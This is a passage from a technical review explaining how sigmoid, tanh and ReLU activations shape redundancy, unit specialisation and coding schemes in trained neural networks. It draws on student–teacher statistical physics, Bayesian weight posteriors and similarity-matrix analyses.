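The information figures overstate the loss because the measure depends heavily on the scale of the activations. Sigmoid outputs differ by at most 1, so no unit's probability can be more than e (about 2.7) times another's. In the published preactivations, the same four units are positive and the other four negative for both orientations in one class, and the signs are reversed for the other class. After tanh, each unit is therefore at 1 for one class and at −1 for the other, so any single unit is still enough to identify the class.

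Tanh removes the difference between orientations in the same class. For example, the first unit had preactivations of 45.3 and 219.4 for two orientations, and tanh maps both to 1. After tanh, the units are less informative about orientation but still encode the class very clearly.

Such large preactivations came from training with ReLU, and a network trained with tanh might not reach them. Lan and Barner trained a separate network with tanh. Its output contained all the information about the class after about 200 passes through the data, compared with 20 for ReLU. Its first hidden layer also reached 0.47 bits, the value the formula gives whenever four of eight units are at 1 and the other four are at −1.

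### Redundancy and polysemanticity

Redundancy is when many units carry the same message, while polysemanticity is when one unit carries several unrelated messages. The neuroscience paper *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* defines a local code by how many stimuli a unit responds to, regardless of how many units respond to a stimulus, so a local code can contain many copies of each unit.

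The units in the three-class example could instead respond to one class each, with an output of 0.9 for that class and 0.1 for the others. The average of the units for A could then serve as A's score. The table shows how far that score falls when the input is from class A and the network loses one of those units.

| Each unit is on for | One copy of each unit | 30 copies of each unit |
|---|---|---|
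| One class | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Two classes | 0.9 | 0.03 |

The drop depends only on the number of copies. If a local unit is copied 30 times, each copy contributes little but is still easy to read. A single unit that is on for two classes can contribute strongly and still be ambiguous. Weak contributions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a unit to respond to several concepts, so the third step of the claim does not follow from the second. A unit that responds to two classes is also not always polysemantic. If A is cats and B is dogs, a unit that is on for both may detect the single concept of furry pets.

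Redundancy is also common in networks without saturating units. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested convolutional networks that use ReLU. They kept random subsets of units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a network with 512 units in that layer, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, about 100 random units were enough to keep accuracy on the training images close to 100%. With 100 classes and 1,024 units, about 200 were enough.

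Each sufficiently large subset of units carried the same information as the whole layer, apart from a little independent noise. This redundancy appeared only in networks that were wide enough, were trained with weight decay and made no errors on the training data. It did not appear in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied image collection, even with 8,192 units in the last hidden layer. That network still made errors on about 8% of its training images.

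*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) used a looser test and did find redundancy. In an ImageNet network trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its images, a random 10% of a layer's units gave a representation more than 90% similar to the whole layer's. The amount of redundancy varied greatly with the training method and the task. This result is compatible with that of Doimo and colleagues, because a similarity score can be high even when the subset lacks details that some tasks need.

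### Width and weight scale

A layer's width and the scale of its weights could make contributions weak even without a sigmoid. If a layer has N units with activations around 1, and each readout weight is around 1/N, each unit contributes about 1/N to the output. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky used this scaling for linear, sigmoid and ReLU units. In a layer of 500 units, a typical contribution is around 0.002 for all three.

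The activation function affects whether a few units can exceed this limit. In the ReLU networks that van Meegen and Sompolinsky analysed, a few units had both activations and unscaled readout weights of order √N. For N = 500, √N is about 22, so such a unit contributes 22 × 22 / 500, or roughly 1. With three classes, there were three such units, one per class. A sigmoid unit's activation cannot exceed 1, so it would need an unscaled readout weight of about 500 to contribute as much.

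The penalty on squared weights, which already favoured split weights in Hinton's family-tree network, also discourages relying on one large readout weight. A single readout weight of 500 adds 250,000 to the penalty, while 500 weights of 1 add only 500 in total. A ReLU unit with a readout weight of 22 also adds about 500, plus the penalty on the larger incoming weights that produce its high activation. The ceiling and the penalty together therefore favour spreading the contribution over many sigmoid units, whereas ReLU allows a few strong ones.

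This comparison comes from a theory of very wide networks whose weight penalty grows with the amount of training data. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky note that, as far as they know, such a penalty is uncommon in practice, so ordinary ReLU networks may not develop such dominant units. A single unit can still strongly affect the output in a sigmoid layer that is narrow or lacks a strong penalty on large weights.

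## How two-sided saturation keeps units from specialising during training

The ceiling on a sigmoid unit's output limits how much the unit can contribute to the next layer, and may also affect what it learns to respond to. A unit specialises when training makes it respond more to one category or pattern than to others. Units that level off at both ends seem to specialise less readily than ReLU units. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) traced this difference to the slope of the activation function. In *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) found a related difference by treating a trained network as a physical system in equilibrium.

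### How the slope steers a unit's weights

Alleman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of inputs into two labels. Each cluster has a random centre, x₁ to x₄, and each training example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. Clusters 1 and 2 share one label, and clusters 3 and 4 share the other. To keep the analysis simple, they fixed every readout weight at +1 or −1 and trained only the weights into the hidden layer. Training the readout weights as well gave essentially the same results.

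For one hidden unit, a training step changes the incoming weights w in proportion to

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ, where εᵢ = a(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

In εᵢ, a is the unit's readout weight, yᵢ is the correct label and ŷᵢ is the network's output, so εᵢ is positive when a higher activation would reduce the error on example i. The slope f′ at the unit's preactivation scales the example's contribution to the weight update. The last factor, xᵢ, gives the direction of the change. Adding a positive multiple of xᵢ to w makes the unit respond more strongly to inputs like xᵢ.

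A linear unit has a slope of 1 everywhere. If the errors are equally large for all four clusters, as the analysis assumes, its weights move along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the two labels. They never move along x₁ − x₂, so the unit does not learn to tell cluster 1 from cluster 2. It could learn this only if its slope differed between the two clusters.

A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 for a cluster that gives it a positive preactivation and 0 for a cluster that gives it a negative one. If a unit starts out active for cluster 1 and inactive for cluster 2, only cluster 1 changes its weights, and the difference between its two responses grows. A tanh unit that responds strongly to cluster 1, however, is on the flat part of its curve for that cluster, so cluster 1 hardly changes its weights. Cluster 2 continues to change them until the unit responds to both clusters about equally.

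A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the four centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the examples have no noise, and the errors stay constant. Training on one cluster then changes the unit's preactivation only for that cluster. The unit has a readout weight of +1, and clusters 1 and 2 have the label 1. The table gives the unit's outputs before training and after enough training to move a linear unit's preactivations by 3.

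| Cluster (label) | Initial preactivation | ReLU output, before and after | tanh output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (label 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 → 3.5 | 0.46 → 0.91 |
| 2 (label 1) | −0.5 | 0 → 0 | −0.46 → 0.87 |
| 3 (label 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.46 → −0.87 |
| 4 (label 0) | −0.5 | 0 → 0 | −0.46 → −0.91 |

The ReLU unit has become a detector for cluster 1. The tanh unit now separates the labels, and the difference between its outputs for clusters 1 and 2 has shrunk from 0.92 to 0.04.

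Tanh can widen a preference before shrinking it, because its slope is also small at strongly negative preactivations. If the unit started at 0.5 for cluster 1 and −1.5 for cluster 2, the slopes would be 0.79 and 0.18. The gap would widen until cluster 1 reached the flat part of the curve, and then cluster 2 would catch up. Small initial weights make such starting points less likely.

The trained networks behaved much as the update rule suggests. The weights of almost all tanh units moved towards the direction that separates the labels, whatever their starting values. Some ReLU units did the same, but others strengthened their initial preference for one cluster within a class. The argument also applies to sigmoid units, since the sigmoid is a rescaled tanh.

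### What the hidden layer retains

To compare whole layers, Alleman and colleagues first tested which groupings of the four clusters a linear classifier could decode from the hidden activations. The clusters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the networks had learned only one of these. The classifier decoded the learned grouping well in both ReLU and tanh networks. It also decoded the other two well, but its accuracy on them rose during training in ReLU networks and fell in tanh networks.

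A second measure, kernel alignment, compares two representations through the similarities between data points. For each representation, a matrix K lists how similar every pair of points is, after centring, and the alignment is

C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Four equally distant cluster centres have an alignment of 0.58 with the labels. A hidden layer that merely preserved this arrangement would therefore score 1 for alignment with the inputs and 0.58 for alignment with the labels. A layer that retained only the labels would score 0.58 with the inputs and 1 with the labels. Tanh layers aligned more closely with the labels, and ReLU layers with the inputs.

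The parallelism score measures whether a label has the same direction in activation space across contexts. For the four clusters, it is the cosine of the angle between the step from cluster 3 to cluster 1 and the step from cluster 4 to cluster 2. The score is 0 when the clusters are equally distant from one another and 1 when the layer retains only the labels. A related test is to train a classifier to tell cluster 1 from cluster 3 and apply it to clusters 2 and 4. Tanh networks did better on both measures.

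The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also depends on the inputs. The researchers gradually moved the cluster centres from equal distances apart to the corners of a square, with clusters of the same label at opposite corners. On the square, the centres satisfy x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ = 0, no straight line separates the labels, and neither type of network aligned well with them. Once the labels were even slightly separable, tanh networks discarded most of the other input structure. ReLU networks changed more gradually and always retained much of that structure.

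Adding enough noise to the training inputs made the tanh networks switch fairly abruptly to representations that preserved the input geometry, as ReLU networks do. This took less noise when the labels were less separable. Two-sided saturation therefore makes units follow the labels only when the labels are clear enough in the inputs.

### Larger tasks and deeper networks

The pattern held in random tasks with 8 or 32 clusters and from one label to one fewer than the number of clusters. Alignment with the labels rose more steeply in tanh networks than in ReLU networks as the arrangement of the inputs became more like that of the labels. However, the classifier test did not always show a large difference, especially in tasks with few labels.

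Alleman and colleagues also trained networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers on tasks with 32 clusters and five labels. Each label depended on combinations of two input variables in the easier version and on all five variables in the harder one, like a test of whether an even number of them are on. Alignment with the labels increased from layer to layer. In the last hidden layer, it was higher for tanh than for ReLU, particularly in the harder task.

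For a more realistic test, they trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on two collections of photographs with ten classes each. They paired the ten classes under five labels, so that each label contained a distinction the network did not need to make. All the measures differed between tanh and ReLU in the same direction as before, though by varying amounts. These experiments measured the geometry of whole layers, while the analysis of how single units specialise comes from the small tasks.

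### Putting a ceiling on ReLU

Unlike ReLU, tanh has a ceiling and is nearly linear around zero, where most preactivations start. ReLU bends exactly at zero. If units stay close to their starting weights, the shape of the curve around zero could matter more than tanh's flat ends.

Alleman and colleagues separated the two explanations by clipping ReLU at 1:

f(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1)

Clipped ReLU still bends at zero, but it is flat on both sides, and its outputs lie between 0 and 1 like those of a sigmoid. In tasks with 32 clusters, it produced almost the same alignment with the labels as tanh. The researchers also shifted ReLU sideways without adding a ceiling, so that its linear part included zero, but this raised alignment only modestly. The ceiling therefore accounts for most of the difference in alignment between tanh and ReLU in these tasks.

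The clipped function has a slope of exactly zero below 0, so it would not remove the unit's preference in the noiseless example above. The preactivation for cluster 1 would rise to 1 and stop, while the one for cluster 2 would stay at −0.5. Noise changes this because it puts some examples from each cluster on the sloping part of the curve. Suppose the preactivations have a mean of 1.5 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both.

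| Average slope | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Clipped ReLU | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Based on these slopes alone, the gap between the clusters grows under ReLU and shrinks under clipped ReLU. The clipping experiment fits the gradient argument because its tasks had noisy training inputs.

Adding a ceiling to ReLU units is enough to make them move only along the direction that separates the labels, but linear units also do this without a ceiling. Ordinary ReLU units specialise because their slope is zero on one side and constant on the other.

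Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide a theory that supports this reading. They studied networks that learn about two binary concepts, such as shape and colour, and calculated how parallel the directions for shape become across the two colours. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the parallelism at the end of training is

p = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

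Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs reflect combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape itself, and ν_y measures the same for the training targets. If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_y is zero and p is 1, whatever the inputs. Very wide networks that use erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, come close to this result. For ReLU, under some further symmetry assumptions, p reaches 1 only if νₓ is at most 1, and p falls towards −1 as νₓ grows.

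The erf result approaches the linear one when the units operate in the steep, almost straight middle of their curve. The units hardly saturate there, so the theory attributes the match between erf networks and the labels to near-linearity rather than saturation. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in these wide networks, applying erf or ReLU never makes the directions more parallel than they were in the preactivations. The more parallel directions in erf and tanh networks must therefore come from the weights learned in training.

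### Similar units in a disentangled layer

In the task with one label, almost every tanh unit separates the label's two values, so an observer could read the label from any of those units. These results therefore do not show that tanh makes single units unreadable. The layer is redundant, as in the earlier example with 30 copies of each unit. A ReLU unit that detects cluster 1 is also easy to read, but it represents a different feature.

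Reading a unit is less straightforward with two labels. Alleman and colleagues gave four clusters the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) and fixed the readout weights. A tanh unit with positive weights to both outputs learned to respond positively to (1, 1), negatively to (0, 0) and hardly at all to the other two. A ReLU unit with the same readout weights learned a strong positive response but a much weaker negative one. About half of the ReLU units, those with non-zero weights to both outputs, each came to respond mainly to one cluster.

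In an idealised version of the two layers, the tanh layer has one unit with positive weights to both outputs and another with a positive weight to the first output and a negative weight to the second. The ReLU layer has one unit for each cluster.

| Labels | Activations of two tanh units | Activations of four ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
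| 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The tanh layer is disentangled because changing the first label from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1) to the activations, whatever the second label is. The sum of the two units gives the first label, and their difference gives the second. But neither unit corresponds to a single label. For instance, when the first unit outputs 0, the labels differ, but an observer cannot tell from that unit alone which is 1.

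In the ReLU layer, each unit shows whether one cluster is present. Changing the first label adds (1, 0, −1, 0) if the second label is 1, and (0, 1, 0, −1) if it is 0. These directions are at right angles, so a classifier that learned the first label for one value of the second label would fail for the other. However, adding the first and last ReLU units gives a linear test of whether the two labels are equal, which is impossible with the two tanh units.

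Two-sided saturation can therefore help an observer who looks for directions across the whole layer while making single units harder to interpret. Alleman and colleagues also see a trade-off for the network, because disentangled representations are compact and help with generalisation but are less suited to storing memories, binding several variables together and possibly learning new tasks with different labels.

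### Specialisation in student and teacher networks

Oostwal and colleagues studied specialisation in a setting where the correct division of labour among the hidden units is known in advance. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with the same architecture. Each network has N inputs and K hidden units, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations divided by √K. The readout weights are fixed, the units have no biases and the inputs are random. The teacher's K weight vectors are orthogonal. For the sigmoid case, the researchers used 1 + erf(x/√2), which rises from 0 to 2.

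The overlap between two weight vectors is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. R is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. When R = S, every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally, so the student is unspecialised. When R > S, each student unit has specialised in one teacher unit, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly has R = 1 and S = 0.

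The theory assumes that training is noisy and continues until the network reaches equilibrium. The most likely states then minimise a quantity called the free energy:

βf = αKε − s

Here ε is the expected error on new inputs, and the entropy s measures how many weight settings produce the given overlaps. The scaled size of the training set is α = βP/(KN), where P is the number of examples and 1/β is the noise level, or temperature. With few examples, the entropy dominates and favours unspecialised networks, because far more weight settings produce them. The error matters more as the number of examples grows.

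In a sigmoid network with two hidden units, the units start to specialise smoothly at α ≈ 23.7. With three or more units, the change is abrupt, as Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr reported in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998). Oostwal and colleagues found four stages with five units.

| α | States of a sigmoid network with five hidden units |
|---|---|
| Below 44.3 | Only the unspecialised state is stable |
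| 44.3 to 46.6 | A specialised state exists, but the unspecialised state has the lower free energy |
| 46.6 to 62.8 | The specialised state is optimal, but the unspecialised state remains stable |
| Above 62.8 | The specialised state is optimal; a state with R < S replaces the unspecialised one and still generalises poorly |

A network can get stuck in one of the poor states because leaving it means passing through weight settings with higher free energy. A larger training set does not remove this obstacle.

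In very wide sigmoid networks, the unspecialised state persists however large α becomes, as long as the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights. Information in this state is spread over many units. With plenty of data, R and S both approach 1/K. For K = 100, each student unit has an overlap of only 0.01 with each teacher unit, so about 99% of its squared weight length lies in directions that the teacher does not use. These irrelevant parts cancel when the student's weight vectors are added, and the sum almost exactly matches the sum of the teacher's vectors. The error is about 0.015, compared with 0.333 for random weights, although no single unit has learned what any teacher unit does.

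In the unspecialised state, every student unit has an equally weak relation to all the teacher units. The student units do not need to have similar weights, and their weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other.

ReLU networks also start out unspecialised, but they specialise smoothly for every K. The transition occurs at α ≈ 6.1 for two units, 6.2 for ten and 2π, or about 6.28, for very many. Beyond it, two states compete: one with R > S and one with R < S. Both generalise well in large networks. In the state with R < S, a student unit can end up with the opposite weights to its teacher unit, so that it is on exactly when the teacher unit is off. The other student units make up for this together, because

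max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x

and many weakly aligned units can supply the missing x. Even in this state, each student unit has a special relation to one teacher unit.

Simulations of networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units agreed with the theory. For each activation function, the researchers ran training 20 times from starting weights that slightly favoured one of the competing states. Both states persisted, and their errors differed much more in sigmoid networks than in ReLU networks. Because the starting weights favoured a state, the simulations do not show how often ordinary training would get stuck.

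### Why sigmoid networks have to jump

The difference between the smooth and the abrupt transition follows from how much a network gains by specialising slightly. Let d = R − S. For very wide networks, expanding the published formulas for small d gives the change in free energy per hidden unit:

| Activation function | Cost in entropy | Gain from lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | ½d² | αd³ / (24π) |
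| ReLU | ½d² | αd² / (4π) |

For ReLU, the gain and the penalty both grow as d². The gain exceeds the penalty once α passes 2π, and specialisation can then grow from zero. For the sigmoid, the gain grows as d³, so the penalty exceeds it when d is small enough, however large α is. Specialisation therefore can't grow gradually from zero, and a specialised state has to appear some distance from d = 0. With the full formulas, it appears at α ≈ 61, where R is already about 0.6.

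Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing the critical values of α between the two kinds of network, because K sigmoid units and K ReLU units do not necessarily have the same complexity, and rescaling an activation function shifts α. The meaningful difference is whether the transition is smooth or abrupt. The same caution applies to a result in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2024), where the transition came later for erf than for ReLU in calculations for networks with two hidden units that learn from one new example at a time.

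The model is also far simpler than most networks in use. It has one hidden layer, and the student and teacher have the same number of units. The equations assume that all student units specialise to the same degree, which excludes networks where only some units specialise. They also assume very noisy training, offset by a very large number of examples.

Later work suggests that the noise assumption is not essential. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1999) had already reported the abrupt transition in sigmoid networks at lower noise levels. For ReLU, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) reported a smooth transition at every noise level. Without noise, it occurs at about 0.57 examples per trainable weight. This calculation also describes networks in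 equilibrium, so it does not show how training proceeds.

Whether the ceiling itself causes the abrupt transition is less certain. Richert, Straat and colleagues (2023), in *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis*, studied GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it also gives a smooth transition. They then mixed it with erf:

g(x) = (1 − δ) · GELU(x) + δ · erf(γx/√2)

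where γ sets the steepness of the curve. Any δ above zero made the transition abrupt. Yet unless δ is 1, the mixed function keeps rising for large positive inputs and has no ceiling. The expansion in d explains why. ReLU and GELU both equal x/2 plus a function that is symmetric around zero, so their gain has no d³ term. Adding even a little erf introduces one. In this model, the jump comes from the S-shaped bend in the curve, which a function can have without saturating at the top.

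## The codes that trained sigmoid networks settle into

The student–teacher model of Oostwal and colleagues predicts whether sigmoid units specialise, but not which categories they respond to once a network has learned to classify. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky determined this for wide networks in a 2024 preprint, which appeared in its final form in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. They found that sigmoid units settle into a few large groups, and all units in a group respond to the same classes. ReLU networks trained in the same way concentrate the task in a handful of units.

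### The weight posterior

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, which depends on the starting weights, the step size and many other details. As van Meegen explains in *Bayesian Supervised Learning*, studying the weight posterior avoids these complications. The posterior is a probability distribution over all the weights a network could have. The probability of a particular set of weights Θ is

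p(Θ) ∝ exp(−E(Θ)/T) · p₀(Θ)

where E is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. The prior p₀ is a Gaussian centred on zero, so large weights are improbable. The temperature T controls how strongly errors count. When T is close to zero, only networks that fit the training data almost perfectly have an appreciable probability, and their relative probabilities depend on the prior alone.

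The prior corresponds to weight decay in training, and the temperature corresponds to random noise added at every update. A network trained with both for long enough is a random sample from the posterior. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled most of their networks with a Monte Carlo algorithm instead, but noisy training produced the same kinds of solution.

### Why dividing by N forces the hidden layer to learn

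In these networks, the score for a class is the average of the hidden activations multiplied by their readout weights:

y = (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N) / N

Suppose a layer has N = 500 units, with activations and readout weights around 1 in size and random signs for the weights. The positive and negative products of activation and weight partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √500, or 22. If the network divided this sum by √N, the score would be around 1. Random hidden features would then be good enough, and training would hardly need to change them, which researchers call the lazy regime.

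Dividing by N gives a score of only 0.045. To reach a score of 1, the 500 products have to add up to 500, so nearly all of them must be positive. The activations must therefore line up with the readout weights. Random features don't, so training has to change the weights into the hidden layer until its activations reflect the classes.

Very large readout weights would also raise the score, without any change in the hidden layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky prevent this by making the prior on readout weights narrower as the number of training examples, P, grows. For a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, the prior amounts to the penalty

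½ (P · Σa² + Σw²)

where a stands for the readout weights and w for the weights into the hidden layer. With 500 training examples, a readout weight costs 500 times as much as an equally large hidden weight.

### Analog, redundant and sparse coding

A unit's code is the subset of classes that activate it. For classes A, B and C, a unit with the code 1-1-0 is on for A and B and off for C. A layer's coding scheme is the collection of its units' codes, and it differs between the three activation functions.

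| Coding scheme | Activation function | Behaviour of the units |
|---|---|---|
| Analog | Linear | All units respond to all classes, but with different strengths |
| Redundant | Sigmoid | Large groups of units share each code |
| Sparse | ReLU | Only a few units have codes |

The coding schemes reflect how readout weights vary from unit to unit. In a linear network, the readout weights follow a Gaussian distribution. A unit's average response to each class depends on its readout weights, so these responses vary continuously across units without forming separate groups.

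For a sigmoid unit in the last hidden layer, the probability of a set of readout weights a is proportional to exp(−P · F(a)), where P is the number of training examples and F does not grow with P. With 500 examples, a set of weights whose F is 0.01 higher than another's is about 150 times less likely. Only the weights at the lowest points of F have appreciable probability, so each unit has one of a few possible sets of readout weights, and units with the same set share a code.

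### Three classes and 500 units

The main test used 500 training inputs, all at right angles to one another. Half were randomly assigned to class A and a quarter each to B and C, so nothing in the inputs themselves grouped them into classes. A network with 500 sigmoid units had to output 1 for the correct class and 0.5 for each of the others.

Nearly all the units fell into three groups, with the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1. A small fraction had the code 1-1-1. The three large groups match the hand-built example with 30 copies of each unit, but here training produced them. The readout weights matched the codes, so a 1-1-0 unit had positive weights for A and B and a negative weight for C.

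Units in the same group had similar but not identical activations, which fluctuated around a clear average for each class. According to the theory, these fluctuations remain however large the network and the dataset become.

Three codes would be enough to solve the task, and the theory includes solutions with only three. These are very unlikely, because the probability of a solution falls exponentially with the number of units times its energy, a measure of how poorly it satisfies the posterior as a whole. With 500 units, a solution with energy 0.02 higher per unit is about 22,000 times less likely. The codes depend on low noise. On the study's temperature scale, no units had codes at 0.08, some did at 0.07, and the full scheme was present at 0.01.

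A ReLU network of the same size learned the same classes with targets of 1 and −0.5. Its three dominant units, one per class, had positive readout weights for their own class and negative weights for the other two. The remaining 497 units had nearly the same readout weights and carried little information about the class.

In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also trained with noise and weight decay, but on a different task, where the answer depends on whether an even number of a few selected inputs are on. No units were strongly related to the answer after training on 100 examples, but a few were after training on 1,000, while most units' weights stayed near their starting values.

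The study suggests that the process reinforces itself. A unit that happens to start slightly better aligned with the task receives larger updates and improves faster. As it reduces the network's error, the other units receive a weaker learning signal, and weight decay dominates their updates. The study did not examine sigmoid units, so it supports only the ReLU half of the comparison.

### How the target values change the codes

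Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also varied the sigmoid network's target score for the wrong classes, while keeping the inputs, the class sizes and the target of 1 for the correct class the same.

| Target for the wrong classes | Codes in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

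The penalty on readout weights offers a partial explanation. Suppose a layer consists of three equal groups and every unit outputs exactly 0 or 1. If each group responds to one class, the score for A requires readout weights of 3 for the A group and 1.5 for the other two to reach its targets of 1 for inputs from A and 0.5 for inputs from B or C. If each group responds to two classes, smaller weights are enough, with 1.5 for the two groups that respond to A (1-1-0 and 1-0-1) and 0 for the third (0-1-1). An input from A then switches on both groups with non-zero weights, giving 1, while an input from B or C switches on only one of them, giving 0.5.

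The average squared readout weight shows how much each arrangement costs.

| Target for the wrong classes | Each group responds to one class | Each group responds to two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.06 | 1.98 |
| −0.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Units that respond to two classes save the most when the target for the wrong classes is 0.5. At 0.1 they save less, which fits the single-class codes found there. The calculation ignores the penalty on hidden weights and the unequal class sizes, so it can't predict exactly when a code disappears. It also leaves out the 1-1-1 units. These add the same amount to a score whatever the class, so they can act as a bias, which the networks in this study lack.

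Whether a sigmoid unit responds to one class or two therefore depends partly on how the designer encodes the correct answers. All four versions of the task use the same activation function, so saturation alone cannot explain why some units respond to two classes.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

For a more realistic task, van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with 100 hidden units on 100 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, using targets of 1 and −0.5. The sigmoid network again developed a redundant scheme, in which units responded to either one or two digits. This is consistent with the equal costs in the last row of the table above.

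A ReLU network with the same width, images, targets and prior had three strongly active units, one for each digit. This comparison isolates the activation function better than the 500-unit task, in which the sigmoid and ReLU networks had different targets.

Both schemes carried over to new images, although the sigmoid units departed from their codes on some of them. The sigmoid units' preactivations varied considerably between training images of the same digit, but their activations hardly varied, because most of the preactivations lay on the flat parts of the curve. Tanh had a similar effect in the small network of Lan and Barner. Saturation can thus make a unit easier to read as a class detector while hiding how images within a class differ.

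With 100 greyscale training photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes, the sigmoid network developed the same coding scheme as for the digits. Unlike with the digits, the scheme disappeared on new photographs, and the network's answers were almost random. Anyone who had labelled the units from the training images alone would have been wrong about how they respond to other photographs.

More data helped somewhat. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, classified 45% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The units in its last hidden layer had clear codes on the training images, and these codes carried over to new images to varying degrees.

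Having clear codes is also different from generalising well. The digit networks made smaller errors on new images than a theory based on random features predicts, mainly because their answers varied less from one sampled network to another, but their average answers were only slightly better than predicted.

### What similarity matrices miss

Researchers often describe a layer by how similar its responses to different inputs are. For two inputs x and x′, the similarity is

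K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

and the values for all pairs of inputs form a similarity matrix, also known as a kernel. Very different coding schemes can produce the same matrix.

Suppose two layers, each with 500 units, distinguish two classes. In the redundant layer, 250 units output 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, and the other 250 do the opposite. Two inputs from the same class have a similarity of 250/500 = 0.5, and two inputs from different classes have a similarity of 0. The sparse layer has one active unit per class, which outputs √250, or about 15.8. The similarities are again 0.5 and 0, although the other 498 units always output 0.

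Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found similar matrices for linear, sigmoid and ReLU networks trained on a two-class task, even though the activations of individual units looked completely different.

Alleman and colleagues calculated kernel alignment from such matrices, so their measure would give the two 500-unit layers a perfect score of 1. Their finding that tanh layers align more closely with the labels than ReLU layers is a sound result about geometry, but it can't show how many units carry each label.

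In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) extended this line of theory to recurrent networks. They found that a strong enough learning signal makes a recurrent network's representations similar across time steps, which does not happen in a comparable feedforward network. They tested their theory on a recurrent network with an erf activation function by comparing predicted and measured similarity matrices. The same limit applies here, because close agreement between these matrices does not show which codes the individual units use.

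The matrices lack this information because rotating the activation space doesn't change them. Suppose two units have activations (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. A 45-degree rotation turns these into about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now responds equally to both classes, but every similarity is unchanged. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky point out that a rotation would hide the structure of both the redundant and the sparse scheme.

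They make a related point about neural collapse, a pattern common in trained classifiers. The activations for training inputs of the same class become nearly identical, and the class averages end up equally far apart. The class averages in the sigmoid and ReLU networks are equally spaced in this way. But rotating the activations preserves the spacing, so neural collapse does not show that a network's units are readable.

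### Reading the sigmoid code in groups

The redundant scheme is dense. If the three large groups in the 500-unit task were equal in size, every input would switch on about two-thirds of their units. Each unit would also contribute very little to the score and respond to two classes, as the first three steps of the claim about saturating networks predict.

A single unit is then ambiguous. If a 1-1-0 unit is on, the input belongs to A or B, and A is twice as likely because it has twice as many examples. Reading a 1-0-1 unit as well resolves the ambiguity, because both units are on for A, only the 1-1-0 unit is on for B, and only the 1-0-1 unit is on for C. In a real network, averaging over several units from each group would reduce the effect of their fluctuations.

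The groups are also easy to find in the last hidden layer, because units with the same code have nearly the same readout weights. An observer can sort the units by these weights and check what a group responds to, instead of interpreting 500 units separately. The fourth step of the claim therefore holds for many single units in this network, but not for small sets of them.

Groups of neurons are harder to read when they overlap. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network trained on a logical formula with 16 variables, arranged in eight pairs. For each pair, the network had to detect whether both variables were true. In the first hidden layer, one pair had positive weights to units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, another to units 0, 6, 8 and 14, and a third to units 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Unit 6 belongs to all three sets, so its activation alone does not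 identify a pair. But each pair has a different set of units, whereas in the redundant scheme hundreds of units share a few codes.

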